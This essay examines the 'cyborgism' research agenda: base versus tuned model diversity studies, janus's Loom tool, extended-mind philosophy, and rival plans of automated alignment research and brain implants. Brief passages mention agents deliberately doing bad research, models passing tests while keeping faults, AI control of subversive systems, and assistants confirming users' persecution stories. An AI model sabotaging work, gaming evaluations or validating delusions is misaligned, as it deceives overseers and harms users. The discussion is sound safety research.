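The claim about narrowing is easier to test. OpenAI conceded in 2022 that some customers found its tuned models much less creative. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions, at two sizes. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the tuned models strongly favoured 7, while the base models came much closer to an even spread. West and Potts also had human judges compare poems in small contests on four topics, with five poems from each of three models. The base model wrote the most original poem every time, but never the most pleasant one, and its poems had the lowest median rank for judges' preference.

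In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each of a set of open-ended requests from real chats and counted how many were distinct in meaning. The base version of Llama 3 8B averaged 8.13 distinct answers, and the tuned version averaged 2.58. But a separate grading model gave the base model's answers an average score of 1.28 and the tuned model's 7.62, so much of the extra variety came from poor answers.

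*The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports a similar gap for Qwen3 14B. Over 200 questions, the base model averaged 9.26 distinct answers out of ten, compared with 3.58 for the tuned model. This count is less convincing. The paper groups answers by the word pairs they share, so the same idea worded two ways can count twice. The questions also come from a test of common misconceptions, so the base model's extra variety may just be a wider range of wrong answers.

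Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, give the best answer so far to how much of the lost variety was error. They tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model with openly published training data, on 15 tasks, drawing 16 answers to each prompt. The two fully tuned versions kept 34 and 38 per cent of the base model's diversity of meaning. They then looked only at correct answers, on tasks where a program could check them. On one set of programming problems, less than a tenth of the loss remained, so tuning had mostly removed mistakes. On mathematics, 57 to 64 per cent of the loss remained, and on instructions with a checkable format, 83 per cent, so on these tasks tuning had also reduced the variety of correct answers.

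Karouzos and colleagues also report a result that complicates the argument for base models. Versions trained with rewards directly from the base model, without the imitation and preference stages, kept 93 per cent of its diversity. Kees Dupuis and janus treated narrowing and growing agency as effects of the same training, but this result suggests that training can increase agency without much narrowing. The evidence is thin because the rewards may have changed these models very little. They solved 50 to 61 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, against 56 per cent for the base model and 80 and 93 per cent for the fully tuned versions.

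The gap may widen as models grow. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) asked models of up to 72 billion parameters for stories beginning "Once upon a time", and had another model label each story's setting, genre, main character's name and five other features. Larger base models told more varied stories, while larger tuned models told less varied ones. Asking a tuned model for several different stories at once reduced the gap but did not close it. As a remedy, Springer and colleagues trained models to write a short list of topics before each text, and stopped the later tuning from changing how the models chose those topics. One model trained this way recovered about 85 per cent of the lost variety in stories, so much of the narrowing can be avoided.

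Kees Dupuis and janus were right that ordinary tuning narrows a model a good deal, but none of these experiments measured whether a base model is a better research partner. On creative writing, Karouzos and colleagues found that tuning removed 63 per cent of the diversity, yet an AI judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. A tuned model is therefore the better choice for a researcher who wants one good draft, while a base model suits someone who wants to be surprised and has time to read through its output.

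Researchers can still get base models, though usually not the best ones. *The Compleat Cybornaut*, a May 2023 guide to the method, predicted that companies would release fewer of their most advanced base models, and the leading companies now generally sell access only to tuned versions. But developers have openly released all the base models in these experiments, and DeepSeek published a far larger one in December 2024. Some recent base models are less raw than GPT-3 was. Olmo 3, for example, had a further round of training on 100 billion tokens of selected material before any tuning began.

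### Working with Loom

janus came to the method by playing a game. In the summer of 2020 the only public way to use GPT-3 was AI Dungeon, a text adventure, and janus was soon spending hours a day on it. The first continuation was usually far worse than what the model could produce with luck, so janus kept pressing the retry button and waiting 15 seconds each time. Often two continuations both deserved a sequel, and the game could not branch. janus built a web page that ran many copies of the game at once. In one of the resulting stories a character began to describe a "Loom of Time" for weaving possible futures together, and a later branch produced part of its operating manual. When janus got direct access to GPT-3, they built it.

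Loom shows a model's alternative continuations of a text as a tree, and the user selects which to continue. Suppose a researcher wants objections to her plan for detecting deception in AI systems. She writes the opening of an imaginary seminar where someone has just presented the plan, and Loom fetches five one-paragraph continuations. Three are off topic, one is dull, and in the fifth a speaker raises a problem she had not considered. She selects that one, corrects a sentence, perhaps adds the first few words of a reply, and asks for five more from that point. Loom keeps the rejected branches, so she can return to them if the new one produces nothing useful.

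If she does this four times, she reads 5 × 4 = 20 passages and arrives at one of 5⁴ = 625 possible paths. Writing out the whole tree would take 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 passages. Each choice among five carries at most

log₂(5) ≈ 2.3 bits

of information, so the four choices together carry at most 9.3 bits. That is very little beside what the model contributes. If each passage is 100 tokens long and each token carries two bits, four passages contain 800. Her choices still matter more than the count suggests, because the selected text becomes part of the prompt and alters the probabilities of everything after it. But she can choose only among the directions that the model offers, which is one reason to doubt that she alone is steering.

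Reading more continuations has diminishing returns. A choice among 100 carries 6.6 bits of information, less than three times as much as a choice among five, but requires twenty times the reading. *The Compleat Cybornaut* recommends five to ten continuations near the start of a tree and fewer than three after a few levels. It also recommends a temperature between 0.5 and just above 1. Temperature controls how often the model picks unlikely tokens, and above 1.5 most models produce gibberish.

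janus reports using anywhere from fewer than five continuations to about 100, depending on how hard it was to get a satisfactory one, and branching again within a paragraph. The largest tree came to some 10,000 pages, with a longest single path of about 300. janus often wrote almost nothing by hand and steered by selection alone. They used the method to try out new concepts, draft posts from outlines and argue with simulated alignment researchers.

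janus also admits that GPT-3 had "not been massively directly helpful" for alignment research, because it was too weak. The benefits they claim are indirect. Long hours with the model taught them how such systems behave, and they say that they understood by 2020 why a model does better when it writes out its reasoning, two years before most researchers took notice. This is plausible, and noticing odd behaviour early is useful in alignment research. But it is one enthusiast's account of about six months' intensive use, with nothing to compare it to. Licklider's study of his own working hours had the same weakness, though he at least kept a tally.

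The method also suits some kinds of work better than others. *The Compleat Cybornaut* distinguishes work that tolerates drift, such as fiction, from work that a single error can ruin, such as a scientific paper, and puts technical alignment research mostly in the second group. It suggests using a base model to produce many directions and a tuned model to pursue the best of them. Wang and colleagues later automated a similar division of labour with a program that switches between the two kinds of model word by word. They report a 21 per cent joint improvement in diversity and quality over the best earlier methods that need no extra training. Their program runs without human involvement, so part of what Loom's users do by hand may not need a human.

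Others built on Loom. Conjecture had an internal version called Bonsai, and programmers could use Python-Loom or Worldspider, which runs inside a code editor. In 2024 Kees Dupuis and Sofia Vanhanen released Pantheon, in which the user writes out a train of thought and simulated characters interject comments. Cyborgism's following has stayed small. LessWrong's *Cyborgism* page, the forum's index to the subject, was still a stub three years after the proposal.

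### Otto's notebook and the text tree

Kees Dupuis and janus want users to steer a model "as if it were a part of their own cognition". In the long run they imagine a "neocortex prosthesis", a model fitted to each user and perhaps guided by recordings of brain activity, though Kees Dupuis admits to knowing very little about the brain.

Philosophers had already asked when a tool becomes part of a mind. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. He hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. A second character, Inga, remembers the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because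 the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

Clark and Chalmers set conditions so that not every book in a library would count as part of a reader's mind. Otto relies on the notebook constantly, can consult it easily, and automatically accepts what he finds there. They were less sure of a fourth condition, that he had consciously accepted the information earlier and written it down for that reason.

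Loom's user might meet the first condition during a period like janus's first months with GPT-3. Access is fairly easy, though reading five passages takes longer than glancing at an address. Loom does not meet the third condition, because a user who keeps one continuation in five rejects 80 per cent of the model's output, and one who keeps one in a hundred rejects 99 per cent. A new continuation also fails the fourth condition, since nobody has read it before. The saved tree fits the conditions better, because it contains passages that the user once chose and kept. If anything in Loom resembles Otto's notebook, it is the tree, but only partly, because a user may keep a passage that is interesting without believing it.

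These conditions apply to beliefs, but thinking involves more than belief. Clark and Chalmers also discussed players of the video game Tetris, who can rotate a falling block on the screen in about 300 milliseconds, including the time to press the button, but take about 1,000 milliseconds to rotate it in their imagination. Players rotate the block to see where it fits, so the rotation is arguably a step in their thinking. Selecting among continuations could be a similar step. Rejecting most of the continuations need not count against this, because people also reject most of the ideas their own minds produce when they brainstorm.

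Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that being coupled to a mind is different from being part of one. They mock the opposite view by imagining a pencil that thinks two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician. Clark replied that a single neuron doesn't think either, and that what matters is whether the whole system does. That answers the joke, but he still needs a reason to count the person and the tool as one system. In Otto's case, the reason is that the notebook is his alone and he can hardly manage without it. Loom's model, however, serves many strangers and would work equally well without this user.

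Adams and Aizawa also hold that thoughts have meaning by themselves, whereas marks in a notebook have meaning only because people interpret them. A language model is a harder case, because philosophers disagree about whether its internal states mean anything by themselves. If they do, the model starts to look like a second thinker, closer to Licklider's colleague than to a part of the user.

In *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), Clark discusses Clynes and Kline's work and argues that humans are cyborgs by nature, even without wires or implants, because their brains so readily build tools such as writing and watches into their ways of thinking. This definition is as broad as Clynes's later one, which counted a cyclist as a cyborg, and it covers everyone, including Loom's users. Clark especially valued "transparent" tools, which fit so well that people stop noticing them. janus shares this aim,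 and told a reader that a good interface should be "invisible". But janus also found that seeing many continuations side by side breaks the user's immersion, because it shows how arbitrary each one is. This is probably an advantage for research, since users who stop noticing a tool may not think to doubt it.

Clark himself has moved in this direction. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he still holds that people naturally form hybrid systems with their tools. He cites a study which found that Go players' moves became more original after programs surpassed them, and not only because the players copied the programs. But he wants users of generative AI to learn what to trust and when. This is good advice, and Loom makes it easier to follow by showing the alternatives. But the advice is hard to reconcile with the example of Otto, whose notebook counted as part of his mind partly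 because he didn't stop to question it. A careful user of Loom questions nearly everything, so under the 1998 conditions the model is not part of that user's mind.

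## Objections to cyborgism, and the rival plans of automated research and brain implants

### Who is steering

A careful user of Loom may question nearly everything the model writes and still not be the one who decides where the work goes. In the comments on *Cyborgism*, the machine learning researcher David Krueger said the most fundamental objection was that nobody knows how to say whether a person retains control over the cyborg they become part of. Kees Dupuis agreed that this was important and replied that the whole point was to find systems where the human stays fully in control. His reply fairly describes a research project, but it also implies that the proposal defined a cyborg by a property that nobody could yet check.

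Another commenter, who liked the proposal, argued that the model steers too, because its training has already determined which continuations are likely and the characters it simulates sometimes pursue goals. A third thought the most likely failure was that the cyborg would develop goals that neither the person nor the model had at the start. This commenter expected that to happen slowly, because a cyborg with no AI agent in it can't act much faster than its human.

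A 2023 experiment suggests that the worry is real. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Those people argued for that side more often, and their answers to a later survey leaned the same way. They could have rejected every suggestion, as a Loom user can, so the ability to reject suggestions does not guarantee control. A base model does not consistently favour one opinion, which should make the effect weaker or at least less uniform. One could test cyborgism similarly by giving several researchers the same question and several different models, and checking whether their conclusions depend more on the researcher or on the model.

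### Speed and dual use

A human who steers perfectly may still be too slow. One commenter cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how far a job speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If the model takes over a share p of the work and does it s times as fast as the person,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

However large s becomes, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), which is 2 if the model does half the work and 10 if it does nine tenths. The commenter would have been very surprised to see cyborgism speed up research by even 50 per cent, which is the limit when the model does a third of the work. That was a guess, and Licklider's tally of his own working hours would support a much higher estimate.

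Kees Dupuis and janus had partly anticipated this. They wrote that merely speeding up existing work would "only buy us so much", and put their hope in kinds of thinking that people could not do before. Amdahl's law doesn't apply to those, because it assumes that the job stays the same. But they admitted that the evidence for such thinking was mostly anecdotal. The law also applies to automated research as long as people check the results. If checking takes a tenth of the original effort, even a thousand agents can speed up the work at most tenfold unless people check less.

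Kees Dupuis and janus worried most about dual use, the possibility that capabilities researchers would adopt the same tools. Suppose alignment needs ten more years of work and dangerous AI is eight years away. If a tool doubles the speed of both kinds of research, alignment takes five years and dangerous AI arrives in four, so alignment still comes too late. If the tool doubles the speed of alignment research but makes capabilities research only a quarter faster, dangerous AI arrives in 6.4 years, after alignment is finished. The plan therefore needs a tool that helps alignment research much more than capabilities research, or a way to keep the tool from capabilities researchers.

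For the second option they suggested "soft barriers", such as giving no public demonstrations and avoiding tools that work out of the box. If these failed, they would keep the code closed, restrict access and, as a last resort, shut the project down. They expected the barriers to be less effective the more the methods sped up research. A tool that plainly works will attract imitators, and one that takes months to learn will also spread slowly among alignment researchers. Loom had such a barrier, whether or not it was intended. When a reader reported that it was fun but frustrating, the reply was that the public version was old and difficult to use, and that the newer ones were private.

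Cyborgism could also help automate the human judgement it relies on, because each time a user picks one continuation out of five, she leaves a record that could help train a program to choose for her. Kees Dupuis and janus warned that people would be tempted to automate this judgement. Yet they also wanted to tune models on data from their users, and janus listed training on human feedback among the improvements they hoped for. They said that this could become ordinary capabilities research if done carelessly, but gave no test for telling when it had.

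Companies built capable agents without help from Loom, so it probably did negligible harm through dual use. The main reason is that few people used it, and such low use was not a success for the plan.

### Losing oneself in the text

Some early users warned of a more personal danger. A commenter called Flipnash, who had built a similar tool and given it up, described a state where the barrier between one's own thoughts and the generated text disappears, much as a player stops noticing the game controller. In that state, remarks by simulated characters hurt. The model will also continue a despairing line of thought as it would any other. Flipnash found that losing sleep made all of this worse.

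janus recognised the experience. They replied that the sight of many branches, which breaks the immersion, had given them some protection. They still thought that only psychologically resilient people should become cyborgs. To a suggestion that long exposure to language models might be driving people mad, janus answered, half in jest, "I was already like this before."

Since then, far more people have spent long hours with chatbots. In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. Those who used it longest reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it, and they socialised less. Participants decided how long to use it, so lonely people may simply have used it more. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is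 about 560,000 people, though many of them would have been ill without ChatGPT.

In a study Anthropic published in January 2026, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used a model to classify about 1.5 million exchanges with Claude. They found a severe risk of distorting the user's picture of reality in roughly one in 1,300, for example where the assistant confirmed a story of persecution. Users tended to rate these conversations more highly than others, so user approval is a poor way to detect the problem, and training on it could make the problem worse.

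These users were mostly talking to tuned assistants, which present one steady character and whose training has made them agreeable. A base model has no such training, and a user who sees it produce five contradictory paragraphs is unlikely to think of it as a friend. But it will continue from a delusional premise without challenging it, and the Loom user chooses which continuations to keep. If she keeps choosing whatever feels most meaningful, she may end up with a text that confirms what she already believed. janus's protection works only if she remembers the branches she rejected.

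### What became of the agenda

Few people worked on cyborgism full time. In November 2023, Gavin Leech and a co-author guessed in *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* that it had about six full-time workers. They guessed that OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was preparing to automate alignment research, had 30 people and about $100 million worth of computing. The *Cyborgism* series on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site, had ended that June.

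The proposal came 66th in LessWrong's vote on the best posts of 2023. First place went to a paper on AI control, which means getting useful work out of AI systems that may be trying to subvert their overseers. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* still listed cyborgism, but with a question mark for its staffing and Pantheon as its only output. The 2025 edition, from Arb Research, covers some 800 papers and posts but does not include cyborgism among the active agendas. People may still use the method privately, but the research programme seems to have faded.

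Kees Dupuis worked on Pantheon as an independent researcher. janus wrote in 2023 that they had stopped working intensively with language models and meant to start again. They later began studying tuned models, whose stable personalities did not fit neatly into their theory of simulators.

### Letting agents do the research

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. But researchers still pursue its goal of automating alignment research, with people checking the results. The main argument for this plan is scale. There are few experienced alignment researchers, and training a new one takes years, whereas a company can run thousands of copies of an agent day and night. If AI also speeds up capabilities research, people working at human speed may be unable to keep up.

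The plan to automate research then depends on whether people can tell good research from bad. John Wentworth argued in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) that someone who hires an expert needs enough expertise to ask for the right thing and to recognise it on delivery. He thinks people understand alignment too poorly to do either. Some faults are hard for a non-expert to spot: a homeowner can see whether a new roof keeps the rain out, but may not discover bad wiring until the house catches fire. This favours cyborgism, because its users do the thinking themselves and may learn from it. A LessWrong moderator praised the proposal on similar grounds, for not hiding the hard part of the problem inside the AI.

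Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), he separates research by how easily people can evaluate it. The easiest case is an agent trying to improve a score that everyone accepts. Experimental science is harder, and conceptual work, such as an argument about how a much more capable AI would behave, is harder still, because there may be no experiment to settle it. He suggests automating experimental work first and using the results to evaluate everything else better. He also worries about agents that do bad work on purpose, which a reviewer would find much harder to catch than honest mistakes.

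Two studies from August 2026 fall near opposite ends of Carlsmith's range. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic work as alignment researchers on ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is a strong result for problems where the agent can use a score to measure its progress. However, the models were small, and a more capable model might learn to pass the test while still having the fault.

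Baig, Joren and Benton tested research judgement in *TASTE*. They gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and compared the models' choice of the better proposal with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the labels 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50, and they estimated that humans would agree 77 per cent of the time. For 92 independent pairs the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) ≈ 0.10

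so the model's true rate could lie anywhere from about 50 to 70 per cent. It may have had no judgement at all, and it was probably worse than the humans. Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026). They scored near chance, except for the OpenAI model in the title, which scored below it. The human figure is itself a warning, since people would disagree with the labels on nearly a quarter of the pairs.

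The first of these results weakens the cyborgist claim that agents would be poor substitutes for researchers until they were almost too dangerous to use, because agents are now better than people at some alignment work. It doesn't refute the claim, since agents this capable may also be close to dangerous. Kees Dupuis and janus did not want alignment researchers to help build agents, but this is now a weaker reason to avoid using them, because the agents already exist and a researcher who refuses to use them does little to slow their development.

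*TASTE* is consistent with the idea that a human should choose the research direction, but it does not show that the human should think with a base model. An expert could choose among proposals unaided and leave agents to run the experiments, which is closer to Licklider's division of labour than to Loom. A direct test would give some experts Loom and others a tuned assistant, then compare how well their proposals turned out.

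### Merging through an implant

Kees Dupuis and janus described the core of cyborgism as reducing the "bandwidth constraints" between a human and a model. Elon Musk had made a similar argument for brain-computer interfaces, devices that read signals from the brain or send signals to it. He founded Neuralink in 2016, and in Dubai in February 2017 he said that people would need to merge with machines to stay relevant, and that the main obstacle was the speed of the connection, especially for output from the brain. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in *The Merge* (2017) that two species competing for dominance will come into conflict, so people and AI would do better as a single team. He thought a merge could take several forms, including electrodes in the brain or a close friendship with a chatbot. He later co-founded Merge Labs, which aims to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound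 instead of electrodes. It raised about $250 million in January 2026 from investors including OpenAI.

Brain implants can work as a safety plan only if people are falling behind AI because their connection to computers is slow, implants speed up that connection soon enough, and the merged system continues to pursue human goals.

People communicate slowly, but in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister argue that thought is hardly any faster. A fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, which conveys only about ten bits a second because English is so predictable. Speech averages about 39 bits a second across the 17 languages that Christophe Coupé and colleagues (2019) measured. Zheng and Meister estimate that people take in about a billion bits a second through their senses and act on about ten, whether they are typing, playing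 a video game or solving a Rubik's cube. They remark that Musk could use a telephone instead of a brain implant. If they are right, the limit lies in the brain, and most of the capacity of a faster connection would go unused.

Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied that this figure leaves out the unconscious control of the body, which needs far more information. An implant might also pick up an image or a hunch that its owner can't put into words. Transmitting this extra information probably wouldn't close the gap with AI, though. A chess player with 35 legal moves needs about five bits to state her choice, and may have several minutes to do it. She loses to a computer because it finds better moves, so announcing hers faster would not help.

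Brain implants are still far from matching ordinary speech. Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, received a device with 1,024 electrodes in January 2024. Many of its threads soon slipped out of place, but after software changes he controlled a cursor at 8 bits a second, against about 10 for an able-bodied person with a mouse. Other groups decode attempted speech. Francis Willett and colleagues reached 62 words a minute in 2023, with about one word in four wrong, and Nicholas Card and colleagues reached 97.5 per cent accuracy in 2024, at about 32 words a minute. People normally talk at around 160 words a minute. These devices are of great value to people who cannot speak or move, but a healthy user can already do everything they offer with a keyboard.

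In 2025 the company Paradromics reported the most impressive rate, more than 200 bits a second, read from the brains of sheep as they listened to sounds. That shows how much an implant can record, but it is little evidence of how fast a person can decide what to say. Musk told the writer Tim Urban in 2017 that people without disabilities might be able to use such a device in eight to ten years. By January 2026, nearly nine years later, Neuralink had enrolled 21 people, all in medical trials. Progress could speed up, perhaps with AI's help, but surgeons would still have to spend years testing each device in people.

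Krueger's objection also applies to the hope that a merged system would keep human goals, and it is harder to answer there. Loom's user can see the model's words on a screen and reject them, but she might mistake a signal sent straight into her brain for her own idea. In 2014, Mariska Mantione and colleagues described a Dutch man who developed a passion for Johnny Cash's music after receiving deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder. He had never much cared for the music before, and he lost the passion whenever the stimulator's batteries ran down. He did not feel that anyone had imposed the music on him. This is a single case, and the doctors were not trying to change his taste, but it suggests that a device can alter what a person wants without the person objecting.

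An implant that only reads from the brain avoids this danger, but it leaves the person and the AI as separate as a keyboard does. An implant that also writes to the brain might join them more closely, but the person's goals would then be only as safe as the system sending the signals. A commenter on *Cyborgism* similarly argued that building a safe extension to the brain means solving the alignment problem and also making the result biologically compatible. Altman's single team would also need to include every powerful AI. A company could still run an AI with no human attached, and by Amdahl's law, that AI would have the advantage wherever the human was the slowest part of a merged system.
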